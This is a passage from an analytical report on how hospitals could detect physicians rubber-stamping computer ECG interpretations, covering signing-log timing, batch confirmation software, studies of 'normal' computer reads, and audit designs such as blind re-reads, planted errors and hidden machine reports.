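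Radiologists can form a first impression far more quickly. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, expert radiologists can tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones better than chance after seeing them for half a second, while untrained people can't. Experienced ECG readers may well have a similar ability. But better than chance is a very low standard for an official reading. A quick impression is more useful for deciding which tracings need a longer look, and a physician who works this way would spend a few seconds on many reports and much longer on some.

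### From time stamps to reading times

Hospitals don't track their physicians' eyes, so an auditor would have to estimate reading times from when reports are signed. If a physician signs one report at 9:00:00, the next at 9:00:12 and a third at 9:00:55, the auditor would estimate 12 seconds for the second report and 43 for the third. The first report's reading time is unknown because there is no earlier signature to count from.

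Each gap covers everything that happened since the previous signature, including loading the report, looking at the tracing, editing the text and clicking the check mark. If the software loads the next report automatically, the gap is close to the time the report was on the screen. Otherwise it also includes the time the physician took to find and open the report.

Several things can make the gap misleading:

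- **Interruptions.** A four-minute phone call makes an unread report look like a careful study. An auditor could discard every gap longer than two minutes, but that would also discard the tracings that the physician really did study for three.
- **Earlier viewing.** A cardiologist may have examined a tracing at the bedside, or discussed it on the phone when the patient arrived, and then sign it that evening in three seconds. That gap is very short, although this tracing may have had the most thorough review of the day.
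- **Changes entered by someone else.** A physician may mark corrections on paper or dictate them for a technician to type in later. The stamps then reflect the technician's typing speed. If the technician enters the changes first and the physician signs afterwards, the physician's gap leaves out the time spent on the original reading.

These problems affect long and short gaps differently. A long gap is weak evidence of how long the reading took, because the physician could have been doing anything. A short gap limits how long the physician could have spent on the tracing in that sitting. A physician who signs five seconds after the previous signature can't have looked at it for longer than that, and nobody can measure several intervals with on-screen calipers in five seconds. The auditor still has to rule out an earlier viewing. A log of views, of the kind GE lists for an older release of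 MUSE, would help and would also record when each report was opened.

### Why the average says so little

Suppose a physician signs 100 reports in 25 minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. The physician could have spent 15 seconds on every report, or 5 seconds on 80 of them and 55 seconds on the other 20.

Now suppose 80 of the tracings are plain and 20 are difficult. Three physicians could produce the same average in very different ways.

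| | 80 plain tracings | 20 difficult tracings | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 15 seconds each | 15 seconds each | 15 seconds |
| Physician B | 5 seconds each | 55 seconds each | 15 seconds |
| Physician C | 64 at 5 seconds, 16 at 55 | 16 at 5 seconds, 4 at 55 | 15 seconds |

Physician B recognises the plain tracings quickly and spends longer on the difficult ones. Physician C signs everything after 5 seconds, and the 20 long gaps are interruptions, which fall on plain and difficult tracings alike. B and C have the same set of 100 times, so their averages, medians and spreads are identical, and they differ only in which tracings got the long times. B averages 5 seconds on plain tracings and 55 on difficult ones, while C averages 15 on both.

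A rule that flagged every reading under 10 seconds would flag 80 of B's reports and none of A's, although A may be clicking at a steady pace without looking. A physician could also easily satisfy the rule by leaving a report open while doing something else.

Real reading times can be just as lopsided. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading took 6 seconds without AI, but the mean was 28 seconds because a minority of readings took far longer. With AI assistance, the median fell to 3 seconds and the mean to 9.5. For one reader with 17 years of experience, the middle half of the times ran from 4 to 40 seconds without AI and from 2 to 4 seconds with it. The readers' diagnostic accuracy didn't change significantly, although if nearly all the long readings disappeared from a hospital's log, it would look like the start of rubber-stamping.

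An auditor who wants to relate reading time to difficulty has to judge difficulty from the tracing, not from the machine's text. A report with eight machine statements takes longer to read and edit than one with two, so even a physician who never looked at the waves would spend more time on it. Comparing only reports that the physician signed unchanged would remove editing time from the comparison.

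The most informative cases are probably tracings that the program wrongly called normal. Their reports have the same text as correct "normal" reports, so if a physician consistently spends longer on them, the cause must be something on the tracing or something the physician knew about the patient. Reading time could also help explain why a physician left the error in place. If the physician hesitates for 40 seconds over a false "normal" and then signs it, they probably looked at the tracing and may need training or less exposure to the computer's opinion. A physician who signs it in 4 seconds, as with every other "normal", may not have looked at all.

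But equal reading times don't prove that nobody looked, because a reader slows down for a difficulty only after noticing it. The British professionals took an average of 22.8 seconds to read a tracing of a heart attack in the back wall of the heart, slightly less than the 24.7 seconds they took on the normal one. Only 61% of them read the heart attack tracing correctly, compared with 88% for the normal tracing. They were all trying to make a diagnosis, but they didn't spend longer on the harder tracing.

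### Times from routine work

No hospital appears to have published the distribution of its over-reading times, so an auditor has no normal range to compare a physician's times with. The closest substitute comes from a telemedicine service in São Paulo. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis in acute chest pain* (Accorsi, Pitta and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,159 ECGs that six emergency facilities in another Brazilian city sent to the service between August 2023 and March 2024. An AI program measured the waves and flagged abnormalities, and one of 17 cardiologists wrote each report.

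The median response time was 75 seconds, and the middle half of the reports took between 50 and 125 seconds. This is turnaround time, which can include waiting for a cardiologist to become free, so the reading itself was often shorter. Accorsi and colleagues credit the AI for the speed, but they acknowledge that they had no comparison group of cardiologists working without it. They also excluded 3,187 tracings as impossible to analyse, including 633 because of atrial fibrillation. The published times therefore leave out some of the tracings where a program's reading most needs checking.

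The times did vary with the diagnosis. For the 202 tracings that the cardiologists diagnosed as STEMI, the urgent type of heart attack, the median was 375 seconds, five times the overall figure. The software gave suspected cases priority, so a longer wait to be read probably doesn't explain the difference. Accorsi and colleagues say the cardiologists were considering and discussing other diagnoses before they committed scarce treatment facilities. This suggests that they didn't just click through the program's alarms. Their caution also meant that at least a quarter of the STEMI reports took almost eleven minutes or longer, although the service required a report within ten.

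However, this comparison groups the tracings by the cardiologists' own conclusions. If a cardiologist dismissed a real heart attack in 20 seconds, that reading would count among the fast, ordinary ones. The figures show that the cardiologists spent longer on the heart attacks they recognised, but not how long they spent on any they missed.

Another Brazilian group plans to time specialists on normal tracings. Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues write in *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network* that the Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais analyses about 7,000 ECGs a day, most of them normal. If 4,000 of those were normal, saving 10 seconds on each would free about 11 hours of cardiologists' time every day.

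*Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs* (NCT07179185), a Federal University of Minas Gerais trial, is a randomised comparison of specialists reading routine ECGs with and without an AI tool that suggests whether each tracing is normal. The planned sample is 710 patients, and a panel of three specialists will decide the correct classification. The main aim is to measure how reliable a verdict of "normal" is with and without AI. The secondary outcomes include the seconds spent on each normal case and the number of ECGs with major abnormalities that a specialist classified as normal, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes registry records.

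Measuring both time and misses is a good design, because a time saving is reassuring only if misses don't rise. But 710 tracings may be too few to detect a rise. If 10% had major abnormalities, each group would contain only about 36 such tracings, and one extra miss would raise the miss rate by almost 3 percentage points. The specialists will also know whether they have the AI's suggestion, and probably that someone is timing them.

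The trial was due to end on 1 November 2025. Its registry record, last updated in September 2025, still lists it as not yet recruiting, and no results have appeared.

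## What batch confirmation means and what it hides

The time between two signatures is informative only if the physician signs reports one at a time. Some software lets a physician sign a list of reports with one click, without any tracing appearing on the screen. People call this "batch" confirmation, but they also use the term for routines in which the physician opens every tracing. An auditor who hears that a department handles its ECGs in batches has to find out which practice the department means.

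| Practice | What happens | Must the tracing appear on screen before the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch assignment | One action sends many reports to one physician's queue | This step signs nothing, so it depends on how the physician signs later |
| Batch reading | The physician signs one report and the software loads the next | Normally yes, because each report opens with its tracing |
| Batch confirmation | One action signs every selected report | No |
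| Automatic confirmation | The software signs any report that meets a rule | No |

### From assigning a batch to signing one

In Cardio Server, an administrator can enable bulk assignment of reports. According to Epiphany Healthcare, the user then selects up to 100 reports and sends them all to a hospital site or a reading physician. The reports still need a signature. Muthal and Kapadia's *MUSE V9 System Summary* (2019) describes how laboratory staff at Massachusetts General Hospital review incoming ECGs and direct each to the right basket. A log that shows 100 reports moving in one second may only record this kind of sorting.

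Cardio Server's "Confirm & Next" button supports batch reading by loading the next report after each signature. A physician can also skip a tracing and return to it later. Northern Light Health's *ECG Management* (2025), a guide for cardiologists at a hospital system in Maine, describes a similar tool in Oracle's software called the Batch Accelerator, which builds a batch from the cardiologist's worklist and loads the ECGs consecutively. Each tracing at least appears on the screen, though the cardiologist may not look at it closely.

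The Oracle software adds the professional fee automatically when the cardiologist signs, so the charge doesn't depend on how carefully anyone read the tracing. The cardiologist also sets an indicator of whether each ECG is normal. If the indicator stays at "None", the result goes into the ordering provider's folder for normal results. A cardiologist working quickly could correct the text of an abnormal report but leave the indicator at "None", and a comparison of the original and final text wouldn't reveal the mistake.

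Philips' *ECG Anywhere Instructions for Use* (2025), the manual for a browser-based ECG system, explains how to confirm a batch of selected ECGs from the worklist "without viewing them first". A physician could filter the list to show only reports classed as normal, then click "Select All", "Confirm" and "OK". If the hospital requires a password for signatures, the physician enters it once for the whole batch.

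Philips notes that batch confirmation is appropriate for ECGs that someone has already reviewed and not yet confirmed, but the steps it lists don't include checking that anyone has reviewed them. An administrator can turn the feature off for the whole site, so a hospital can easily find out whether its physicians are able to sign this way. It is much harder to find out how often they use it on tracings they haven't seen.

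No public document appears to show an ECG system confirming reports by rule, for example by signing every "normal ECG" after 48 hours. In the confirmation procedures that Philips and Epiphany Healthcare describe, a person always gives the command. Philips's "asynchronous" confirmation could be mistaken for automatic signing, but the physician still clicks "Confirm" and then moves on while the software completes the task in the background. Cardio Server also has a "stored" status that includes studies filed without an interpretation, but those studies are unsigned.

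A hospital without automatic confirmation may still have official ECG readings that no physician has reviewed. If a physician selects all the "normal" reports every morning and signs them without looking at them, the program's interpretation becomes the official reading, just as it would under automatic confirmation.

### When the physician reads on paper

A physician can also study every tracing without the software recording the review. *ECG MUSE Procedure* (Bergo, Butala and colleagues, 2007; revised 2019) sets out the paper routine that clinic laboratories use at HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota. Staff give the physician a printout with the machine's interpretation. The physician writes any changes on it, signs it and returns it to the laboratory. A staff member then opens the record in MUSE, checks the patient's details, types in any changes and presses the confirm button.

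Suppose a physician spends 40 minutes on 30 printouts and changes five of them. The next morning, a clerk confirms the 25 unchanged ones at ten-second intervals. An auditor who mistook the clerk's time stamps for the physician's review times would conclude that the physician had rushed through 25 reports and corrected none. These numbers are invented, but the routine could produce such a log.

The clerk doesn't need to see the tracing either. An earlier version of HealthPartners' *ECG MUSE Procedure* (2007), as it stood in 2014, describes a "clerical layout" that displays an editable record without the waveform. So even a log of exactly what was on the screen could show no tracing before the signature, although the physician had read the report carefully.

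Staff also enter the name on the report by choosing an over-reader from a list. That physician's name then appears on any reports the staff confirm. A clerk who moved from one physician's pile to another's without changing the selection could credit the second pile to the wrong physician.

Typing creates other problems for anyone comparing the machine's text with the final text:

- If the clerk overlooks a handwritten correction, the physician appears to have missed the error.
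- Staff may add a note about how they recorded the ECG, such as the patient's position, before the physician reads it. A count of all textual differences would include that note as a physician's edit.
- If staff rerun the comparison with an earlier ECG, MUSE restores the original 12SL statements and deletes any changes.

Delays are hard to interpret too. Staff check the list of unconfirmed ECGs weekly and reprint any older than a week. A signature nine days after the recording could mean that the physician has just read a reprint or that a clerk has just found an old printout.

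The returned printouts are better evidence than the log if the laboratory keeps them. A handwritten correction shows that the physician engaged with that report. But a signed printout with no other marks doesn't show this, and neither does an electronic signature on unchanged text. HealthPartners also let some clinicians over-read directly in MUSE, so the same archive may contain reports from both routines.

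### Reports that the program calls normal

Signing reports unseen is easiest to defend when the computer report is normal. *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department* (Winters, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022) is the study Smith summarised of 989 ECGs that the computer read as normal. None of the patients needed emergency catheterization (a procedure to examine and reopen the heart's arteries) within four hours of arrival, including the 60 whose final readings differed from the computer's in a clinically significant way.

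Other studies had similar results. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues) found no final diagnosis of a heart attack or other acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart) among 2,275 patients. It also cites *Safety of computer interpretation of normal triage electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) and the 989-ECG study for a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that 99% of "normal" verdicts were right. That figure can't count every clinically significant difference as an error, since 6.1% of the 989 ECGs had one. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* goes further, concluding from several settings that one can safely trust a program's verdict of "normal".

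At the rate in the 989-ECG study, a physician who signed 1,000 "normal" reports without reviewing them would leave about 61 clinically significant differences uncorrected. About 45 would involve ST-segment or T-wave changes, 10 possible poor blood supply to the heart, 6 inverted T waves and 3 a prolonged QT interval, with some reports in more than one group. Just over 20 of the 61 patients would be admitted to hospital, though not necessarily because of the ECG.

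Deutsch and colleagues' data give a lower estimate. The program labeled 1,170 of their ECGs simply "normal", and cardiologists reclassified at least 36 of these, including 26 as "borderline" or "abnormal". That is 31 changed verdicts per 1,000 reports, including 22 changed to "borderline" or "abnormal".

At ten seconds each, reading 1,000 of these reports would take 2 hours and 47 minutes. The physician would make a clinically significant correction about every three minutes at the rate in the 989-ECG study, or move a report to "borderline" or "abnormal" about every eight minutes at the rate in Deutsch and colleagues' study. Many of the ST and T wave changes may be vague findings that wouldn't affect treatment, but signing reports without looking at them still saves little time relative to the number of corrections missed.

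The outcomes in these studies are also relevant to deciding whether a physician can delay reading an ECG that the computer labels normal. The researchers were interested in delay because emergency departments try to have a physician check the ECG of anyone with chest pain within ten minutes, and these checks interrupt other work. In Deutsch and colleagues' study, an emergency physician saw every ECG immediately anyway, and the treating physician had it in the chart. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the reading could safely wait until the physician evaluates the patient, but they explicitly don't encourage physicians to skip it.

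An over-reader often reads the tracing after the emergency, too late to arrange an urgent procedure. The over-read can still correct the permanent record, note a prolonged QT interval that matters for the next prescription, or prompt someone to call a patient back. A study that counts only urgent catheterizations can't measure any of these benefits.

#### Heart attacks that the outcome can miss

Smith objects that a computer can overlook several signs of a blocked artery that don't meet the usual criteria for STEMI. These include unusually large T waves early in a heart attack, damage to the back wall of the heart, and slight ST changes in the limb leads. He concedes that such cases are rare. Bracey, Meyers and Smith took a similar position in 2022 in an article titled *Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG including those with a computer interpretation of "normal."*

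Whether a patient has a catheterization within four hours depends partly on whether someone recognises the problem. If the program and the emergency physician both miss a blocked artery, the patient may not have the procedure until the next day, or may go home without it. The study would then count this patient as evidence that the "normal" reading was safe.

Deutsch and colleagues' results partly answer this objection, because doctors would often have diagnosed a missed blockage later in the visit, and they diagnosed none in these patients. But 98.6% of the patients went home, and the researchers didn't follow them afterwards. They acknowledge that their study doesn't directly address blocked arteries without the STEMI pattern. Even if the true rate of emergency catheterization were three or four per 1,000, a study of 989 patients could also find none by chance.

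Both studies also used the cardiologist's final reading as the standard for the ECG. In Deutsch and colleagues' study, cardiologists entered that reading during their ordinary work. If some of them had signed "normal" reports without looking at the ECG, the program's errors in those reports would have counted as agreement. Because some final readings may have been signed this way, they can't establish that the practice is safe. The evidence supports letting ECGs with a normal computer reading wait for a physician's review, but it gives little support for confirming them without that review.

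### What unseen signing looks like in a log

Unseen signing would leave some recognisable patterns, but ordinary work can produce each of them.

| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of signatures within a few seconds | The signer can't have looked at each tracing in that sitting | The physician read the tracings earlier and signed them together |
| No record that the signer opened the report | The signer apparently never saw the tracing | The physician read a printout or the preliminary copy in the patient's hospital record |
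| A block of signatures only on "normal" reports | Someone may have filtered the list and selected everything | The physician filtered the list in order to read similar tracings together |
| A long run of unchanged text | Nobody may be correcting errors | The program was right, or someone else had already corrected the text |

Background confirmation could also produce a cluster of signatures. If the software completes several requests at once, the time stamps may be closer together than the physician's clicks were. In hospitals that require a password for each signature, a password log might help distinguish the two, because 60 signatures after a single password entry would point to batch confirmation. The log still wouldn't show whether the physician had read the tracings beforehand.

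Records of steps taken before confirmation are more useful. Philips' software can record who approved an ECG and when, as a separate step from confirming it. Cardio Server lets a user mark a report as "read", with a signature and time stamp, before anyone confirms it. Suppose a trainee marks 40 reports as "read" over an hour, and a cardiologist then confirms all 40 in two minutes. The log is good evidence that the trainee reviewed the tracings, but much weaker evidence that the cardiologist did.

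An over-reader's text can also match what was already in the interpretation box for reasons unrelated to trust in the machine. At Niagara Health, the box may contain an emergency physician's preliminary reading as well as the machine's statements. If the emergency physician has corrected an error, the over-reader can agree with the correction and change nothing. Philips' software lets physicians confirm separate reports from AI algorithms whose results they can't edit, so the revision rate for those results is zero however carefully physicians review them.

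A software fault might also make it look as if a physician left a report alone when they had corrected it. GE warned hospitals about a fault in the web editor of some MUSE NX systems, which could occur if a physician clicked "Sign" while a drop-down box was still open. GE told users who encountered the fault to log in again, repeat their edits and sign again, which suggests that the first edits might not have been saved.

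The longer a run of unchanged "normal" reports, the harder it is to explain by chance. In Deutsch and colleagues' study of emergency ECGs, cardiologists moved 2.2% of "normal" reports to "borderline" or "abnormal". If a physician reading similar ECGs changes reports at the same rate, and each report is independent, the chance of leaving 100 in a row unchanged is 0.978^100, or about 11%, so an attentive physician could easily have such a run. For 300 in a row, the chance is about 0.1%. An auditor who found several runs that long would have good reason to suspect that the physician wasn't reading the tracings, or was missing what the study's cardiologists caught. At a check-up clinic with healthier patients, runs of that length could be ordinary.

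## How an audit could tell review from rubber-stamping

A signing log can raise the suspicion that a physician is rubber-stamping reports, but to confirm it, an auditor needs to know what the physician does when the machine is wrong. A hospital could find out by having experts re-read a sample of tracings, by planting wrong machine statements in the queue, or by hiding the machine's report until the physician has written a reading. Comparing physicians who receive similar tracings would be cheaper but less informative.

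### Re-reading a random sample

The auditor draws a random sample of confirmed reports, both changed and unchanged, from a period that has already ended, so physicians can't read more carefully because of the audit. Experts then read each tracing without seeing the machine's report or the signed one. They should have any other information the original reader had, such as the patient's age and previous ECG. A checklist works better than free text for recording their findings, because an expert who doesn't mention the QT interval may have found it normal or may not have checked it.

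The audit treats the experts' answers as correct (the reference standard). Comparing them with both the machine's text and the signed text gives the rates of machine error (e), correction (s) and unneeded edits (f) for the hospital's own reports.

The main cost is the number of tracings, because only the wrong reports count towards s. If 10% of machine reports are wrong, 500 re-read reports yield about 50 errors. If physicians corrected 40 of the 50, the correction rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about

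±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = ±0.11

The true rate could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. The table shows how many reports the experts would have to re-read at other error rates, again assuming a correction rate of about 80%. The last row uses the error rate from the Japanese medical check-ups.

| Machine error rate | Reports needed for ±11 points | Reports needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | About 2,500 |
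| 5% | 1,000 | About 4,900 |
| 2.2% | About 2,300 | About 11,200 |

These numbers are for a whole department. If 20 physicians signed the 500 reports, each physician's share would contain only two or three errors, and someone who missed two out of two could just have been unlucky. Measuring each physician's rate to within 11 points would take 500 reports per physician, or 10,000 in all. With two experts each spending two minutes on every tracing, that would take about 670 hours of expert time, compared with 33 hours for the department-wide audit.

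An audit has to re-read both the changed and unchanged reports to measure what share of the computer's errors physicians catch. Suppose physicians changed 180 of 1,000 reports, and experts find 40 errors among the other 820. If 160 of the changes were real corrections, physicians caught 160 of 200 errors, or 80%. If only 40 were, they caught 40 of 80, or 50%. Re-reading only the unchanged reports would save time, but it would show only how many errors remain in them.

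### Planting wrong machine statements

An auditor can create 50 wrong reports instead of re-reading 500 tracings to find them. Experts choose old tracings whose diagnosis they all agree on. The auditor gives each one a plausible but wrong machine report, such as "normal sinus rhythm" for atrial fibrillation, and adds it to the physician's queue under a fictitious patient's name. The share that the physician corrects directly measures s for the planted errors. Planting some correct reports as well would give an estimate of f. This design can't estimate e, because the auditor decides how many planted reports are wrong.

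Airports have long tested their security staff this way. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who press the alarm button learn immediately whether the threat was projected. If it was, they have to inspect the bag again with the projected threat removed.

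The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a smaller share of real items (79%) than of projected ones. Similarly, planted errors in an ECG queue might be better for ranking physicians than for estimating how many real errors they catch.

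In the earlier years, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person tested, which took 214 tests on average. The numbers for ECG readers would depend on how much they differ from one another. If similar numbers applied and one report in 100 contained a planted error, a physician who read 40 reports a day would need about 250 working days to complete even 100 tests.

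Raising the share of planted errors would speed up the audit, but it could also make physicians more alert than usual. The best evidence for this effect comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's routine work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share was 50%, and missed only 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but an ECG audit that planted errors in half the reports would probably overstate how many errors physicians catch in routine work.

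#### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The planted report must never be filed under a real patient's name, because a treating physician might act on the false text before the over-reader corrected it, and the over-reader might not correct it. The hospital can avoid this by attaching the report to a copy of an old tracing under a fictitious identity, provided it also keeps the copy out of patient records, billing and automatic alerts.

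Evans and colleagues took similar precautions by creating fictitious names and identification numbers, supplying suitable histories, and blocking the planted cases from official interpretation. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report saw a message that the case was a test. An ECG system would need to reveal the test before a physician who spotted an acute heart attack started phoning wards to find the patient. Reading planted tracings would also delay the reading of real ones, though only slightly if one in 100 were planted.

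All 14 radiologists gave written consent, and the hospital's review board approved the study. Telling physicians that planted cases will appear at unannounced times is fairer than deceiving them completely, but it may make them more careful. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case during the nine months, but each saw only about eight, which is far too few to judge an individual.

#### How planted errors fail

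Physicians may learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners at one airport considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. A physician who looks up a fictitious patient and finds no admission or order could also spot the test. Repeating tests can make the scores hard to interpret. At the airport, average scores rose over the four years and the tests became worse at distinguishing between screeners, but the researchers couldn't determine whether the screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the images before.

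If the auditor plants absurd errors, nearly every physician will pass. The best source of realistic errors is probably a blind re-read of past reports, because it finds mistakes that the program made and physicians signed.

### Hiding the machine's report at random

In this design, the software picks reports at random, perhaps one in ten, and leaves the interpretation box empty. The physician writes and saves a reading, then sees the machine's text and can revise the reading before signing. The other reports show the machine's text from the start, as usual. Because the software chooses at random, the two groups should have equally difficult tracings.

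Physicians in both groups can see the machine's text before they sign, so the simplest comparison is how often the signed report differs materially from it. Suppose the two differ in 12% of 500 reports where the text was hidden at first, and in 6% of 500 where it wasn't. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so physicians in this example evidently depart from the machine's text more often when they have to read the tracing first. The gap doesn't show whether the signed report or the machine's text was correct, so this design can't estimate e, s or f without an expert reference.

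With an expert reference, the hospital can calculate s separately for each group. If physicians correct 85% of errors when the text is hidden first and 50% when it isn't, they can recognise most of the errors but often miss them when the text is visible from the start. If both rates are 50%, training is more likely to help than changing the display. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correction rates of 80% and 90%, an auditor needs about 200 wrong reports in each group, or 2,000 reports per group if 10% are wrong.

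The saved first reading also shows how far the machine moves the physician. For measurements, the auditor can use the "weight of advice", a standard measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe in their study of pathologists:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (machine's answer − first answer)

If a physician measures a QT interval of 440 milliseconds, sees the machine's 480 and signs 470, the physician has moved 30 of the 40 milliseconds toward the machine's number, which is a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the machine, and 1 means adopting its number. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and they relied on it more when time was short. A hospital should run the test in the normal queue, because physicians may rely on the machine less in a quiet training session.

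Brailer and colleagues found that seeing the computer's text cut reading time by 28%, so hiding it for one ECG in ten would add about 4% to total reading time. Urgent alerts would still have to reach the treating team immediately.

A physician can defeat the design by typing "normal" into the empty box, waiting for the machine's text and copying it. Some could also find the text on a printout or in the patient's record. Even if nobody cheats, an empty box forces physicians to read the tracing, so the group with hidden text shows what they can do when they have to, and only the other group shows what they do in ordinary work.

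### Comparing readers who receive similar tracings

If a hospital assigns tracings to physicians at random, each physician should receive about the same share of machine errors. Any large difference between two physicians' revision rates that isn't due to chance must then come from s or f. The comparison can't estimate s, f or e, but it needs no experts, and the hospital may already have the data.

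Comparing how often physicians revise particular statements is more useful than comparing their overall revision rates. If most physicians delete "anterior infarct" from a fifth of the reports that contain it and one physician almost never does, the auditor knows which tracings to send to the experts. Even comparing overall rates requires fairly large samples. An auditor would need about 550 reports per physician to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a revision rate of 18% and one of 12%. In a department of 100 physicians, about five would look unusual by chance at the customary 5% threshold.

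The comparison can fail in several ways. If an electrophysiologist receives most of the pacemaker patients, the computer reports they review will contain many more errors than a colleague's. If a whole department is equally lax, nobody stands out. And two conscientious experts can disagree widely on the same tracings, which is also a problem for audits that use an expert's reading as the right answer.

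### When experts disagree

Salerno and colleagues' *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003) reviewed studies of ECG reading from 1966 to 2002. Physicians of every specialty made frequent errors when judged against experts, but cardiologists also disagreed substantially with one another. So some of the "missed errors" in any audit will be differences of opinion.

Hibbitt, Brimicombe and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, compared how two highly experienced cardiologists read ECGs from SAFER, a British screening study. Older adults recorded the ECGs at home by holding a small device between their thumbs. The cardiologists independently reviewed 1,843 of the recordings and gave the same answer for 86.1%. Agreement after allowing for chance was 0.58, where 1 is perfect. One cardiologist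 diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 38% of the patients and the other in 26%.

An auditor who used either cardiologist as the reference would have concluded that the other missed cases. The first labeled 235 recordings as atrial fibrillation, the second labeled 179, and they agreed on 144. The second would have missed 91 of 235 cases (39%) if the first were the reference, and the first would have missed 35 of 179 (20%) if the second were.

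Hospital ECGs should be easier to agree on, because they have twelve leads and trained staff record them. Hibbitt and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which cardiologists agreed on the diagnosis for 99.7% of 2,592 twelve-lead ECGs, but 93% of those ECGs were normal. In SAFER, an algorithm and a nurse had already removed most of the easy recordings. Agreement also depends on the finding. In *Physician accuracy in interpreting potential ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction electrocardiograms*, 124 physicians judged tracings that might show a heart attack needing urgent treatment, and their agreement was only 0.33 on the same scale.

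#### How disagreement distorts the correction rate

An audit can underestimate how often physicians correct errors if its expert objects to even a small share of the correct reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine reports are wrong and physicians correct 80 of them. A single expert re-reads all 1,000 and finds the 100 real errors, but also objects to 45 of the 900 correct reports, which the physicians had left unchanged. The audit would count 145 errors and 80 corrections, for a correction rate of 55% instead of 80%.

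Having a second expert read the tracings independently would remove many of the false errors. If that expert also objected to 5% of correct reports, and the two experts' mistakes were unrelated, they would both object to only two or three correct reports. In practice, more false errors would remain because the same ambiguous tracings will mislead both experts.

A third reader is useful when two readers disagree. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, emergency physicians and cardiologists disagreed on 296 of 905 ECGs. An expert who re-read the 296 sided with the cardiologists on 150, the emergency physicians on 81 and neither on 65. If the researchers had assumed the cardiologists were right, they would have used readings that the expert rejected in almost half of the disputes.

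Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, show how to keep a panel from knowing which cases are under suspicion. They audited cervical smears that a Polish screening programme had called negative before the women developed cancer. For each of these slides, they added two others chosen at random. Three pathologists read the whole set independently, and at least two had to agree. An audit of suspicious ECG reports would need similar decoys, but a random sample of ECGs already contains plenty of ordinary tracings.

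The auditor can also count only clear errors, such as those that every panel member finds independently and that could alter care, but this leaves far fewer errors to count. In *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, a panel disagreed with general practitioners' readings of 43 of 265 ECGs, or 16.2%. The panel disagreed with both the reading and the treatment decision in 15 of 300 cases, or 5%. If 5% of reports had clear errors, an audit of 500 reports would find about 25, and the margin of error for an 80% correction rate would widen to about 16 percentage points.

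An audit based on clear computer errors will overstate how well physicians catch subtle ones, because clear errors are easier to catch. That limitation is acceptable when the aim is to detect rubber-stamping, because a physician who leaves "sinus rhythm" on a tracing of obvious atrial fibrillation is much harder to excuse than one who disagrees with the panel about a borderline Q wave.

### Gaming the measures

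Once physicians know how the hospital judges them, they can improve their numbers without reading more carefully. The table compares the signals an auditor might use.

| Signal | What would raise suspicion | Innocent cause that looks the same | How a reader could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall revision rate | It is far below the machine error rate | The experts counted differences of opinion as machine errors | Reword correct reports |
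| Revision rate by statement | The reader almost never deletes a statement that colleagues often delete | More of the reader's patients really have the finding | Delete the statement from a fixed share of reports |
| Correction rate | Clear errors remain in many wrong reports | The sample has few errors, and the reader was unlucky | Learn to recognise planted reports, or add "cannot rule out" to everything |
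| Time | Plain and difficult tracings get the same few seconds | The reader studied the tracings earlier | Leave abnormal-looking reports open while doing something else |
| Signing pattern | Many signatures at once, with no record of opened tracings | The physician read on paper and a clerk confirmed the reports | Open each tracing briefly and sign one at a time |

Measuring f alongside s exposes several of these tricks, because needless rewording and blanket hedging both raise f, the share of correct reports that a reader changes. A blind re-read is probably the hardest audit to game, since the physician can't know which reports the auditor will choose. Planted errors are easier to game, particularly if pay depends on the score, as it does for screeners at some airports.

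Signing patterns can expose extreme cases of rubber-stamping. The Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011) describes a radiologist who signed more than 70,000 reports in eight months but viewed images fewer than 5,900 times. Even if he never viewed the same study twice, he looked at the images for at most about 8% of the reports. Unqualified assistants had read most of the images. Dozens of reports were signed under his name while he was on flights without internet access.

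When investigators demanded the access records, he told employees to destroy them and fabricate new ones showing that he had viewed the images. A hospital should therefore keep its logs where the people under audit can't edit them. But even a secure log can only be used to identify physicians who don't open the tracings, because a physician who opened every tracing for one second would have a perfect viewing log.

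### Audits that already exist

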